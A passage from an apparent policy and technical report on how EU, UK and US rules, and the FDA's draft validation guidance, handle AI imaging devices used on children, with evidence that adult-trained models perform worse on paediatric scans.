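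Article 13 may be more useful to a paediatrician. It requires the instructions for a high-risk system to give, when appropriate, its performance for specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used. A hospital could use this to press the maker of an all-ages product for separate results in children. The maker of a product intended only for adults would not have to report any.

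#### Dates now in force

These duties do not yet apply. The original Act would have imposed them on medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a package of amendments, the Digital Omnibus on AI, and the Parliament and Council adopted it on 8 July 2026. The law firm Cooley says it took effect on 27 July 2026.

Danish Standards, Denmark's national standards body, lists the new deadlines in *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*. The duties for high-risk AI begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU laws already regulate. The second date applies to medical devices, including those that are only software. Danish Standards explains that companies needed technical standards and guidelines before the requirements began. For developers of software for all ages, such standards could define "sufficiently representative"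 more precisely.

The Act applies its high-risk duties to products already on sale by the deadline only if their design later changes significantly. A chest X-ray product that entered the market in 2027 could therefore stay on sale without meeting Article 10. Developers update AI models often, though, and a major redesign would make the product subject to those duties.

#### The overlap with device law

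Some of the AI Act's duties, such as risk management and technical documentation, resemble those in the device Regulation. SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* explains that the Commission will be able to limit the AI Act's application where a sector's own law contains similar requirements. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* includes medical devices among these sectors.

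The device Regulation has general rules on risk and clinical evidence, but no provision for software that matches the AI Act's reference to people under 18 in Article 9 or its detailed rules on training data in Article 10. If the Commission read "similar" broadly enough to treat the general rules as a sufficient substitute, it could remove the few duties that add something for children.

In December 2025 the Commission also proposed a separate revision of the device rules. The revision would rewrite Rule 11 so that more software could fall into lower classes, and would stop the AI Act's high-risk requirements from applying directly to medical devices. The AI omnibus did not make these changes. It amended the AI Act and two other regulations, neither of them on medical devices, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). SCL notes that the omnibus ended the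 AI Act's direct application to machinery but not to medical devices.

The device proposal needs its own approval from the Parliament and Council. Software that moved from class IIa to class I would no longer need a notified body's review, so it would also lose its high-risk status under the AI Act. The manufacturer's evidence would still have to match its claim, but no outside body would check this before sale.

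### The United Kingdom

#### Current rules

Great Britain left the EU's system before the 2017 Regulation took full effect. Its Medical Devices Regulations 2002 still follow the older EU directives, while Northern Ireland applies the newer EU rules. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) is the regulator, and private approved bodies do the work that notified bodies do in the EU.

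The British rules have no equivalent of Rule 11. Diagnostic software generally reaches class IIa if it allows "direct diagnosis", meaning that it gives the diagnosis or decisive information for it. Much other software falls into class I, where the maker declares conformity and registers the product. The maker of chest X-ray triage software might argue for class I because a radiologist reads every image and makes the diagnosis. The MHRA could reply that flagging a pneumothorax provides decisive information. Rule 11 would put the same product in at least class IIa.

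Under MHRA guidance on voice technology, products that only transcribe or summarise consultations, draft letters or suggest codes for a clinician to review are not medical devices. Device law therefore does not require anyone to show that such a product can recognise a young child's speech.

British law also contains less about patient groups than the EU Regulation. It requires makers to carry out a clinical evaluation and to state the device's intended purpose if this is not obvious to users. Non-binding MHRA guidance from 2023 advises software makers to include the intended population in that statement. As in the EU, the binding text mentions children in connection with hazardous substances but does not require makers to test software on children.

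#### Recognition of foreign approvals

A maker can also bring an EU-certified product to Great Britain without a separate British certificate. Transitional rules allow devices that comply with the EU Regulation onto the market until 30 June 2030, and the MHRA has proposed making this recognition indefinite. Two similar chest X-ray products might therefore reach the same British hospital after different checks, one certified by a notified body and the other on its maker's own declaration.

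The MHRA also wants to rely more on other regulators. *UK Regulator MHRA Takes AI and MedTech Agenda to AdvaMed 2026* (2026), a government press release, describes plans to expand recognition routes with trusted regulators, including the FDA. This would spare makers duplicate reviews, but the MHRA would not gain any evidence that the first regulator never requested. If the FDA cleared a device with no stated age limit and no data from children, recognition would allow it into the National Health Service (NHS) with the same gap in evidence. The MHRA could prevent this by requiring a clear statement of the patient group before it grants recognition.

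#### Planned reform

The MHRA has planned since 2022 to move much software into higher classes, in line with the international framework that the MDCG uses. Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026) reported that the agency was consulting on draft premarket regulations for Great Britain, with responses due by 19 June 2026. If triage software now in class I moved to a higher class, an approved body would check whether the evidence covered the patients in the manufacturer's claim.

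Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026) described government amendments to the Health Bill that would support a future licensing regime for devices. The Department of Health and Social Care published an impact assessment of the regime, *Health Bill* (2026), in the same month. Depending on the detailed rules, licences could in principle carry conditions about patients, such as a minimum age or a duty to collect data from children.

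#### The National Commission

In September 2025 the MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare. Alastair Denniston, who heads a UK research centre on the regulation of medical AI, chaired it, and Patient Safety Commissioner Henrietta Hughes was deputy chair. According to the UK Human Rights Blog's *National Commission calls for evidence on the regulation of AI in healthcare* (2026), the formal call for evidence opened on 18 December 2025.

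The health technology outlet HTN reported the results of the consultation in *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Of respondents, 73% disagreed that the current framework was sufficient to ensure safety and performance standards, and 61% thought its requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. Such consultations attract people with strong views, so the figures are not an estimate of opinion across the health service.

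The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. It found that many makers place AI software in class I themselves, which limits understanding of the risks and benefits to patients. It recommended a clearer definition of a medical device and a classification system that addresses this weakness. It also proposed staged authorisation, in which selected healthcare providers would use a product under extra controls while gathering the evidence for full authorisation.

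Staged authorisation could help children if the first providers included children's hospitals. A product that began in adult hospitals would gather more evidence about adults, and could then receive full authorisation while still lacking evidence about children. To avoid this, the MHRA would have to require age-specific evidence before fully authorising any product whose claimed use includes children.

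In the foreword to the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), the chairs described a public wish to consider AI's impact "not only on some people, or on the majority, but on everyone". The Commission treats health equity as part of safety and performance. Both principles could support reporting results separately by age, but HTN's detailed account of the recommendations does not mention children.

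The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, in the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations* (2026). This commits ministers to a direction of reform, but manufacturers can keep using the existing classification until new legislation takes effect.

#### The AI Airlock

The AI Airlock is the MHRA's regulatory sandbox, where companies and the regulator work together on real products to find out where the rules or the usual evidence fall short. Taking part does not authorise a company to sell its product. The first group included software that predicts outcomes in chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung condition found mainly in older adults.

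Applications for the sandbox's third phase opened on the day of the government's response. The Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026) describes the phase as covering post-market surveillance and the safe management of AI-enabled devices throughout their life, and does not mention children. The sandbox would still suit a paediatric question, such as how a manufacturer should choose an operating point for infants when few scans exist. The MHRA could select such a project without waiting for new legislation.

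### Who must produce evidence from children

In all three systems, the validation a maker must do depends on the use it claims for its device. None requires the maker of software intended for adult patients to test it on children before sale, even if hospitals are likely to use it on children.

| | Who must produce evidence from children | When |
|---|---|---|
| United States | A maker whose indications include children, if the FDA asks for such data to support them | During FDA review; Section 515A adds only existing information about affected children, mainly in PMA applications |
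| European Union | A maker whose intended purpose includes children, unless it can justify relying on other evidence | Before CE marking; the AI Act adds representative data for high-risk devices from 2 August 2028 |
| Great Britain | A maker whose intended purpose includes children, unless it can justify relying on other evidence | Before sale; in class I, no outside body checks the evidence first |

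## What a validation study must show

A manufacturer that includes children in its claim for a device needs evidence that the device works in them. FDA's draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) gives the fullest account of what a regulator expects from such evidence. It covers topics from training data collection to label wording and applies to all the main US routes to market. EU clinical evaluation covers many of the same topics in less technical detail.

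The guidance is non-binding, and every page of the draft carries the words "Not for Implementation". The FDA invited comments until 7 April 2025. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* did not include the draft among the four final guidances on its priority list. In April 2026 Michelle Tarver, who heads the agency's device centre, said that staff were still going through the comments (MedTech Dive, 2026). In October 2026 the agency made the final version a top priority for fiscal 2027, according to *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026). There was no sign of a final version by early December. Makers still have reason to follow the draft, because the FDA based it on its experience of reviewing AI-enabled devices.

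The draft does not mention children, though it lists age among patient characteristics and refers makers to separate guidance on age-specific data. Its one full example is software that screens electrocardiograms (ECGs, recordings of the heart's electrical activity) for an invented "Disease X". The study behind the software excludes everyone under 22, but the software's predicate, the older product it is compared with, is indicated for patients 18 and older. The example treats the two indications as "similar", so a maker could apparently drop the predicate's only paediatric patients, the 18- to 21-year-olds, and still show equivalence.

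### Separate data and separate sites

A model can score well on images it has already seen without having learned anything that applies to new patients. The FDA therefore wants makers to keep test data away from the engineers who develop the model, and to describe the controls they use. Even engineers who never see the test data can tune the model to it if they see the results, adjust the model and run the same test again. To prevent this, makers should fix the study protocol and statistical plan before they begin, and report any difference between the version they tested and the version they release.

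When images are scarce, keeping training and test images separate can leave too few for either purpose. Suppose a company has 60 X-rays of infants with a pneumothorax. If it trains the model on all of them, the model may improve, but the company will have none left to test whether it did. If it keeps all 60 for testing, it can measure the model's performance on these infants, but the model will have been trained without any such X-rays. Using 30 for each helps training a little and makes the test very imprecise.

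Test data should also generally come from hospitals other than those that supplied the training data, because a model can learn features of a particular scanner or clinic that happen to accompany the disease. One of the FDA's examples is a ruler in photographs of melanoma, a skin cancer. If doctors place a ruler beside the moles that worry them, a model may learn to recognise rulers instead of melanoma, and testing it on photographs from the same clinic would not expose the mistake.

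The agency considers a single test site generally inadequate and suggests that at least three geographically diverse US sites may be appropriate. A maker that uses foreign data should explain how the patients and medical practice compare with those in the United States. The maker of SmartChest trained its model on French images but tested it on US cases.

A study at three sites may still include few children. Three general hospitals might together supply only a handful of newborns, and three children's hospitals might all be large teaching centres that see unusually severe cases. Age can also be confounded with site. If most of the sick infants in a dataset come from one children's hospital and most of the healthy ones from general hospitals, a model could learn to recognise that hospital's scanner settings instead of the disease. It would still score well on a test set with the same imbalance.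 Collecting both sick and healthy infants from every site reduces this risk.

### The reference standard

The FDA asks makers to explain how they established the reference standard, how uncertain it is, and what they did when it was missing or unclear. If it rests on clinicians' judgements, the file should give:

- the number of clinicians and their qualifications;
- the information they had and the grading rules they followed;
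- the method for settling disagreements;
- the amount of disagreement, and whether it is normal for the task.

These clinicians should not know the device's output, and people who use the device in the study should not know the reference result.

The agency asks for the clinicians' qualifications but does not say that specialists in children's imaging must label children's images. If radiologists who rarely see infants label a normal thymus as abnormal, the study would count a device as correct for making the same mistake and wrong for ignoring the thymus. Measuring the radiologists' disagreement separately for children's images would help to detect such errors, but not those that all the radiologists make.

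The definition of the disease may suit only adults. In the FDA's example, a patient has Disease X if an ultrasound scan shows a heart wall at least 15 mm thick. Cardiologists judge a child's heart wall against the normal range for the child's body size, because a wall much thinner than 15 mm can be abnormal in a toddler. A company that applied the adult threshold to toddlers would classify some sick children as healthy, and its study would count the software's failure to detect their disease as a correct result.

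### Which patients the test set contains

A test set is representative if its patients resemble those the device is intended for. The FDA asks for a comparison of the two groups on disease severity and subtype, sex, age, race, ethnicity, height and weight, and on scanning equipment and conditions. Height and weight are especially useful for children. If the records lack some of this information, the maker should explain why and justify using the data without it.

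Wide age bands limit what such a comparison can reveal. The lowest band in the Disease X example is "under the age of 40". This works for adult-only software, but in a product for all ages it would group newborns with 39-year-olds. An average age is even less informative. The FDA also warns in its example that performance in patients under 40 may be uncertain because they made up only 10% of the study. That 10% was 2,500 people, far more than the number of children many test sets would include if the maker took patients as they came.

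A study can also exclude patients from its results after they enroll. Many devices check image quality first and refuse to analyse poor images. The FDA points out that some of these may be difficult cases rather than poor images, so a strict quality check can make a model look more accurate than it is. This problem is more likely to affect children than adults because children often move during a scan.

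Suppose a study includes 100 children with a disease. The software rejects 20 images and detects the disease in 72 of the other 80, so the maker could report a sensitivity of 90%. The FDA recommends a further analysis that assumes the software would have failed on every rejected case, which here gives 72%. The true sensitivity for all 100 children could be anywhere from 72% to 92%, since the software might have detected the disease in all 20 rejected images. The share of rejected images also matters because those children get no result.

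### How a pooled result can hide children

The FDA warns that when a maker reports only overall performance, good performance in some groups can mask poor performance in others. This could easily happen, for example, in a test set of 200 diseased patients, of whom 190 are adults and 10 are children.

| Group | Diseased patients | Detected | Sensitivity | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
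| Adults | 190 | 181 | 95.3% | 91% to 97% |
| Children | 10 | 6 | 60.0% | 31% to 83% |
| All | 200 | 187 | 93.5% | 89% to 96% |

A confidence interval expresses the uncertainty that comes from testing a limited number of patients. If researchers repeated the study many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true value. The FDA wants an interval with every performance figure but does not prescribe a formula. The table uses the Wilson interval, which works better in small samples than the simplest method:

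Limits = [p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed sensitivity, n is the number of diseased patients, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval.

For the main result, the agency expects a maker to set a performance goal before the study and compare it with the confidence limit, not just the observed figure. In the Disease X example, the lower limit for sensitivity must be at least 75%. If the goal here were 85%, the device would pass because its pooled lower limit is 89%, even though it missed four of the ten sick children.

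The device would have passed even if it had missed all ten cases in children. Pooled sensitivity would then have been 181 out of 200, or 90.5%, with a lower confidence limit of about 85.6%. If the adult result stays the same, poor results in children alone cannot make the pooled test fail at these proportions.

The separate result for children is informative but not very precise. The whole Wilson interval lies below 85%, which suggests that the device falls short of the goal in children, but it might miss anywhere from one sick child in six to more than two in three. Even the suggestion of a shortfall depends on the method, because the more conservative exact interval runs from 26% to 88%, which includes the goal. If the device had found eight of the ten children, the Wilson interval would have run from 49% to 94%. That interval also includes the goal, so the result would not have supported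 a useful conclusion.

#### When a subgroup needs enough patients

The FDA recommends subgroup analyses by factors including sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital and equipment. It recommends that a subgroup be large enough for a firm conclusion only when the manufacturer makes a specific performance claim about it. For other subgroups, the manufacturer should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients" so that the results have some meaning.

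This distinction leaves open how many children a study needs when a device's indications include them but the company makes no specific claim about them. A company that advertises 90% sensitivity in infants has clearly made a specific claim and needs enough infants to support it. A company whose indications cover "all ages" may argue that it has made no separate claim about infants, and that ten are a reasonable number. The agency could answer that if the device performs poorly in a subgroup, it may be unsafe for those patients and may only be authorised for a narrower population. But a reviewer could make that argument more easily with data from 100 infants than from ten.

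Tarver's comments in 2026 point towards a stricter reading. According to MedTech Dive, Tarver said that makers should validate AI in the population it is intended for. This does not settle how many patients in each age band an adequate validation needs.

A maker that tests four age bands separately and then advertises whichever ones pass has four chances to succeed by luck. If each band has a 2.5% chance of a false pass, the chance of at least one false pass is nearly 10%. The FDA asks makers to decide in advance how they will control such errors.

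### How many children a study needs

A standard approximation gives the number of diseased patients needed to estimate sensitivity with a chosen margin of error:

n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) ÷ d²

The expected sensitivity is p, and the margin on either side is d. If a maker expects 90% sensitivity and wants a margin of five percentage points, n is 3.84 × 0.09 ÷ 0.0025, or 139 after rounding up.

Only children with the disease count towards the sample size for sensitivity, because healthy children provide no information about it. If 5% of the children scanned have the disease, a study that enrols them without selecting for disease needs about 2,780 children to find 139 cases. Estimating sensitivity separately for each of four groups (newborns, infants, older children and adolescents) requires four times as many children in total.

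| Margin of error | Diseased children per band | All children per band at 5% prevalence | All children in four bands |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 points | 35 | 700 | 2,800 |
| 5 points | 139 | 2,780 | 11,120 |
| 2.5 points | 554 | 11,080 | 44,320 |

The main test of Annalise Enterprise had 3,252 cases, all from adults. A study of a single disease, with a margin of five points in each paediatric age band, would need more than three times as many. Prevalence may also differ between bands, in which case the rarest combination of age and disease determines how long the study takes.

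If a device's true sensitivity is 90%, a study with 139 cases has only about an even chance of achieving a lower confidence limit of at least 85%, because an observed sensitivity slightly below 90% would put the limit below that goal. For an 80% chance, the usual formula gives about 360 diseased children per band. A device with a true sensitivity of 95% needs fewer because its sensitivity is further above the goal.

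The FDA asks makers to allow for the similarity between repeated measurements in the same patient, because treating them as if they came from different patients makes confidence intervals too narrow. The effect can be large for newborns in intensive care, who may have an X-ray every day. If a study uses ten X-rays from each of ten babies, and the correlation between results from the same baby is 0.5, the 100 X-rays carry about as much information as 18 independent ones (100 ÷ [1 + 9 × 0.5]).

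Evidence from adults can sometimes reduce the number of children a study needs, if the maker can justify borrowing it.

#### Enriching the sample

A maker can also reduce the total by using an enriched sample, which means choosing children by whether they have the disease instead of taking every child who arrives. For each age band, it might search hospital archives for 139 children with the disease and add 139 without it. Those 139 would be enough to estimate specificity with the same margin if specificity is also about 90%. The study would then need 278 children per band and 1,112 in all, a tenth of the earlier figure.

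One drawback of enriching a sample with diseased children is that it no longer shows how often a flag is correct in ordinary use. This share, the positive predictive value, depends on how common the disease is. If half the children in a sample have the disease, a device with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity is correct in 90% of its flags. Among 1,000 children with a prevalence of 5%, the same device flags 45 of the 50 who have the disease and 95 of the 950 who don't, so only 45 of its 140 flags, or 32%, are correct.

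A maker can correct a predictive value by recalculating it with a realistic prevalence. The FDA does a similar calculation for Disease X, assuming that 20% of 1,000 patients have the disease. The software correctly flags 168 people and wrongly flags 136, so about 55% of its flags are correct. At a prevalence of 5%, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the share would fall to about 21%. Many of the diseases concerned are rarer in childhood, which is a reason to be careful about applying adult predictive values to children, even when the model is equally accurate in both groups.

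A validation study can overstate a device's accuracy if its cases are badly chosen. Children with an obvious, confirmed diagnosis are easier to find in archives than those whose disease was mild or whom doctors missed, and a sample of obvious cases makes sensitivity look better than it is. Specificity will also look too high if the comparison group contains only clearly normal scans, because the study has left out children with other conditions that resemble the disease. Studies can reduce these biases by taking consecutive confirmed cases and comparing their severity with that of ordinary patients.

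Enrichment also reduces only the number of healthy children a study needs. The maker still has to find 139 children with the condition in each band. If three hospitals each see ten newborns a year with the condition, collecting 139 takes more than four and a half years. Using archived scans shortens the wait, but older scans may come from equipment that hospitals no longer use.

### Clinicians with and without the software

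An accurate model does not necessarily make its users more accurate. A radiologist may ignore a correct flag or accept a wrong one. For software that helps clinicians interpret images, the FDA says the main evidence is therefore usually a reader study, which compares clinicians' performance with and without the device. For more autonomous software, the model's performance on its own matters more. Some devices need both kinds of evidence.

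In a typical reader study, several radiologists read the same set of images twice, some weeks apart, once with the software's output and once without. Researchers compare both sets of readings with the reference standard. Because the images are the same, any improvement with the software cannot be due to an easier set of cases.

For children, the result depends on who reads the images. A specialist in children's imaging may recognise a false flag over a normal thymus and dismiss it. An emergency doctor who mainly treats adults may accept the flag and order a CT scan, which exposes the infant to more radiation. A study that used only specialists could therefore make the software look safer than it would be in a general hospital at night. The FDA lists the user's skill level among the factors a subgroup analysis may need to cover.

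#### Human-factors testing

Human-factors testing examines whether people can use the finished product without making dangerous mistakes. The FDA expects makers to analyse every user task. They should test a task with representative users if a mistake in it could cause serious harm. For devices without such tasks, makers may choose a less formal evaluation to show that users understand the output.

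Such a test could examine how doctors respond to "NOT PROCESSED", the message SmartChest shows for patients outside its age range. A hurried doctor might read it as a technical fault and try again, or assume that the software had found nothing. Researchers could show the message to doctors during a simulated shift and see what they do next. This would require no images of diseased children, so it is one of the cheaper ways to reduce the risks of a device for adults in a hospital that also treats children.

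Under the draft, patients and caregivers, including parents, also count as users if they operate a device, interpret its output or make decisions based on it. The manufacturer should give them instructions at a suitable reading level or explain how they will manage without instructions.

### What the label should disclose

The FDA recommends that the label describe the development and validation data, including where they came from, how many patients they cover and how the maker established the reference standard. The label should also report performance in important subgroups, with confidence intervals, and any known limitations. For example, users may benefit from knowing that the training data included only a few patients with a rare form of a disease.

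If a device has several operating points, the agency wants subgroup results for each one where applicable. A table of sensitivity by age at each cut-off could show that a model gives all children lower scores than adults, which the AUC would not reveal. A hospital could then see whether a lower cut-off would suit its younger patients, if the maker had tested one and the authorisation allowed it.

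The draft proposes a similar level of detail for the summary that the FDA publishes after authorisation. It suggests, but does not require, a model card, which is a short standard description of a model's purpose, data, performance and limitations. The card would list groups that are poorly represented in the training or test data. A paediatrician could learn from it that the test set for an "all ages" product included only ten children with the disease.

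The FDA says that telling users about a significant risk in a subpopulation of intended patients may not adequately control that risk. The maker of the device that found six of ten sick children might therefore not be able to keep its all-ages indication just by printing the 60% sensitivity on the label. It might have to raise the minimum age, or improve the model and test it on more children.

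## How models built on adults perform on children

A model trained only on data from adults usually performs worse on children, and worst on those under two. *Performance of adult-trained artificial intelligence models in paediatric imaging* (Laborie, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies in which researchers ran an adult model on children's images without retraining it. Eighteen of the studies reported a fall in performance. Some falls were a few percentage points, while others left the model useless for the task.

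### What the scoping review covers

Laborie and colleagues conducted a scoping review, which maps the research on a question without combining the results into one estimate. They searched four databases for work published between January 2014 and June 2025 and screened 5,642 abstracts. They included studies in English that applied an adult model to patients under 21 and reported a numerical result. They excluded studies of models built for children, studies that gave results only after retraining, and conference abstracts. Half of the 20 included studies tested commercial products.

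Some of the 20 studies used the same children, so they are not 20 independent tests. The reviewers count 16 groups of children because three groups appear in more than one study, but their tables suggest more overlap. Two pneumonia studies used 5,856 X-rays from the same hospital in Guangzhou, two lung-outlining studies appear to share 161 X-rays, and two organ-outlining studies share 359 CT scans from a public archive. Counting each of these pairs once leaves 13 groups.

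The reviewers rated most of the studies at high risk of bias in how they selected patients, often because the images came from one hospital or a narrow age band. All the studies used stored images, so none shows what happened to a child after a wrong result. Many also had no adult comparison group and instead compared their results in children with figures from earlier papers on other patients. Models often lose accuracy at a new hospital even in adults, so age may not explain the whole drop in accuracy.

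### Smaller targets: lung nodules

In 2023 Hardie and colleagues tested two programs that search chest CT scans for lung nodules. The 59 patients were aged 4 to 17 and had known or suspected cancer, so a nodule could mean the disease had spread. MONAI, a deep-learning program, had found 95.5% of nodules in adults but only 53.1% in these children. FlyerScan, an older program that relies on image features its designers chose, had found 83.9% in adults and found 68.4% in the children. A hospital choosing between them on adult results would have picked the program that missed more nodules in children.

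The main explanation is that the children's nodules were smaller, averaging 5.4 mm across compared with 11 mm in the adults. A typical child's nodule therefore has about an eighth of the volume of an adult's and takes up far less of the scan.

Another 2023 study, by Salman and colleagues, suggests that nodule size accounts for much of the problem. They ran a Siemens product on scans of 30 patients aged 12 to 18, and it found 39% of the nodules on scans with 1 mm slices. When they excluded nodules smaller than the software was designed to find, the figure rose to 68%, the bottom of the range Laborie and colleagues give for adults. On 3 mm slices, it rose from 26% to 49%. Adolescents' chests are close to adult size, so a model can fail on small targets even in the age group where other tasks go best.

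Radiation dose may add to the difficulty, because radiologists try to keep it low in children and a lower dose makes the image noisier. In a later study by Hardie's group, two nodule programs found fewer nodules on low-dose scans than on standard scans of the same young patients, especially nodules under 5 mm, according to Applied Radiology's *CAD May Decrease Sensitivity of Pediatric Low-Dose Lung CT Scans*. Salman and colleagues saw no such effect when they simulated lower doses, but their software found only about a quarter of the nodules at any dose, so it had little room to get worse.

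Hospitals have no obvious alternative to these adult programs. The 2025 review *Pediatric pulmonary nodules* found no nodule detector trained on children's scans, and no collection of children's nodules in The Cancer Imaging Archive, one of the largest public sources of cancer images.

### Different anatomy: organ outlines

Radiotherapy teams outline healthy organs on a CT scan to keep radiation away from them. Software can draw these outlines, but a model trained on adults has learned only the size, shape and position of adult organs.

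The effect of age is clearest in a 2015 study by Candemir and colleagues, whose program used adult lung shapes to outline lungs on chest X-rays. Its Dice score was 0.95 in adults, 0.94 in patients aged 11 to 17, 0.83 in those aged 2 to 10, and 0.37 in those under 2. An infant's lungs are more triangular than an adult's, the diaphragm sits higher, and the heart fills more of the chest.

In *Deep Learning Auto-Segmentation Network for Pediatric Computed Tomography Data Sets* (2024), Kumar, Yeo and colleagues trained a model on adult CT scans to outline seven organs. Laborie and colleagues report that it scored 0.80 to 0.92 in adults and 0.07 to 0.65 in children aged up to 2. According to the study's own abstract, average scores in the youngest group fell below 0.5 for the bladder and spleen, but scores for the liver and kidneys were consistent across ages. The two accounts conflict on the liver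 and kidneys, but both report that the model performed poorly on some organs in the youngest children.

Averages across all ages can hide poor performance at particular ages. In an earlier conference abstract, *Are paediatric-specific neural network models needed for auto-segmentation of organs*, Kumar, McIntosh and colleagues pooled everyone under 18. Their adult model scored between 0.71 and 0.84 depending on the organ, compared with 0.83 to 0.93 in adults, and they called this satisfactory. Averaging across organs can also hide large drops for individual organs. Chatterjee and colleagues tested TotalSegmentator, a widely used outlining model, on 359 scans of children aged up to 16. Its mean score was 0.73, compared with 0.81 in adults, but for the adrenal glands, which are small even in adults, the score fell by 40% to 49%.

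In *PSAT*, Kirscher, Faisan and colleagues (2025) tested whether organ size alone explained why models trained on adults perform poorly on children. While training a model on adult scans, they shrank the organs by up to half their volume, instead of the usual maximum of 29%. The score for children's bladders rose from 0.66 to 0.80 without any children's scans in the training data. The score for the prostate rose only from 0.13 to 0.24. A two-year-old's prostate has about a tenth of the adult volume and a different shape, so shrinking an adult's does not reproduce it.

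### Normal growth that resembles disease

An adult vertebra that is shorter at the front than at the back has often partly collapsed. A growing child's vertebrae can be slightly wedge-shaped without injury, so a program that diagnoses fractures by measuring vertebral height may not be able to tell this normal shape from a mild fracture.

Alqahtani and colleagues tested two programs for detecting fractures, both designed for adults and partly guided by an operator. In their 2017 study of 137 children, SpineAnalyzer detected 18% of fractures, although earlier studies had reported a sensitivity of up to 94% in adults. In 2019 it detected 26% to 31% in 50 children, while AVERT, a more detailed program, detected 36% to 41%. In 2020, on scans of 420 children, AVERT had a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, but it detected only 46% of the mild fractures.

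SpineAnalyzer's specificity in the 2017 study was 97%, so it raised few false alarms even though healthy vertebrae can be wedge-shaped. False alarms and missed fractures have the same cause. If healthy and mildly fractured vertebrae overlap in shape, a cut-off strict enough to avoid flagging the healthy ones will also miss many of the fractures. Most of the children in these studies had conditions that can weaken bone, such as osteogenesis imperfecta (brittle bone disease), so the missed fractures could have affected their treatment.

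Chest X-rays provide clearer examples of false alarms. Shin, Son and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic performance of artificial intelligence approved for adults*, ran Lunit INSIGHT, a Korean product for adults, on 2,273 X-rays of patients aged up to 18. The software gave the normal thymus of a four-month-old girl a score of 88 out of 100 and labelled it as both a nodule and consolidation, meaning lung tissue filled with fluid or pus.

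The software also flagged many normal hearts as enlarged. The study's figures imply that it flagged about 154 X-rays for this and that only 18 of the flags were correct. Radiologists judge heart size by comparing the width of the heart with the width of the chest. A ratio of up to 60% is normal in a newborn, but the limit in adults is 50%.

Other models make this error too. A team led by the US hospital Cincinnati Children's used four public collections of adult X-rays to train models to detect enlarged hearts, then tested them on healthy children (*Was This AI Tool Tested in Children?*, 2026). With all four collections, the models wrongly flagged the youngest children most often, especially those under two.

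### Operating points set for adults

Shin and colleagues reported an overall accuracy of 87.5% for Lunit INSIGHT in children, compared with the 97% to 99% that its maker reports for adults. Even 87.5% overstates the software's performance, because the radiologist found no abnormality in 84.7% of the X-rays, so software that never flagged anything would have been 84.7% accurate. Sensitivity was 67.2%. The radiologist also saw the software's output before deciding on the reference standard, which may have made the two agree more often.

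After the researchers excluded findings of an enlarged heart, 81.5% of the software's remaining errors were in children aged 2 or under, who supplied only a third of the X-rays. The software was therefore wrong on about a quarter of X-rays from this age group and about 3% of those from older children.

Some of these errors might come from the cut-off rather than the model's ability to recognise disease. Lunit INSIGHT raises a flag when its score passes 15 out of 100, a cut-off meant for adults. Shin, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing adult-oriented artificial intelligence for pediatric chest radiographs by adjusting operating points*, used 4,727 X-rays to look for better cut-offs, then tested them on 2,630 later X-rays from the same hospital. For pneumothorax in children aged 2 or under, the best cut-off in the first set was 3.

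| Pneumothorax, age 2 or under | Cut-off 15 | Cut-off 3 |
|---|---:|---:|
| First set: sensitivity | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| First set: specificity | 0.998 | 0.943 |
| Later set: sensitivity | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Later set: specificity | 0.997 | 0.969 |

The AUC for this age group in the first set was 0.978, so the model ranked the X-rays well even though the adult cut-off missed half of the cases. Lowering the cut-off appeared to solve the problem in the set used to choose it, but it helped much less in the later set. Laborie and colleagues report a rise in sensitivity from 0.5 to 0.6, but the 0.5 comes from the first set and the 0.6 from the later one.

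Both results depend on very few children. The published rates imply about eight cases of pneumothorax in the first set and five in the later one, where the lower cut-off detected three instead of two. The 95% confidence interval for three out of five runs from 23% to 88%. The increase in false alarms is easier to estimate, because many children had no pneumothorax. In the later set, the lower cut-off would raise false alarms from 3 to 31 per 1,000 X-rays without a pneumothorax.

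A German study of the same software, *Deep learning for pediatric chest x-ray diagnosis* (Agarwal, Rau and colleagues, 2025), suggested the opposite. In 958 children aged 2 to 14, the best cut-off was 44.5, well above the adult value. Using it instead of the adult value raised specificity from 82.3% to 92.4% but lowered sensitivity from 87.5% to 80.0%. The team included staff of the software's maker. They excluded children under two and chose one cut-off for all findings. Only two patients had a pneumothorax, while false alarms for consolidation and enlarged hearts were common.

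No single "children's setting" would therefore suit this product, because the best cut-off depends on the finding, the child's age and the harm that each type of error would cause. A similar problem occurs in adults. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* describes a general X-ray study in which a product detected 46.8% of pleural effusions in outpatients at its default cut-off and 87.2% at a lower one. Manufacturers often do not let hospitals change the cut-off. A new cut-off also cannot correct a model that gives healthy children higher scores than sick ones. A cut-off high enough to exclude the thymus that scored 88 would also exclude every real abnormality with a lower score.

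### Tasks that transfer better

The two exceptions in the scoping review are a thyroid model and a radiotherapy tool. Ha and colleagues (2025) tested the thyroid model, AI-Thyroid, on 128 patients in South Korea and the United States. It estimates from ultrasound images whether a thyroid nodule is cancerous. Its AUC was between 0.913 and 0.929, compared with 0.922 to 0.938 in earlier studies of adults. The result held in both countries, although the share of cancerous nodules was 41% in one group and 18% in the other.

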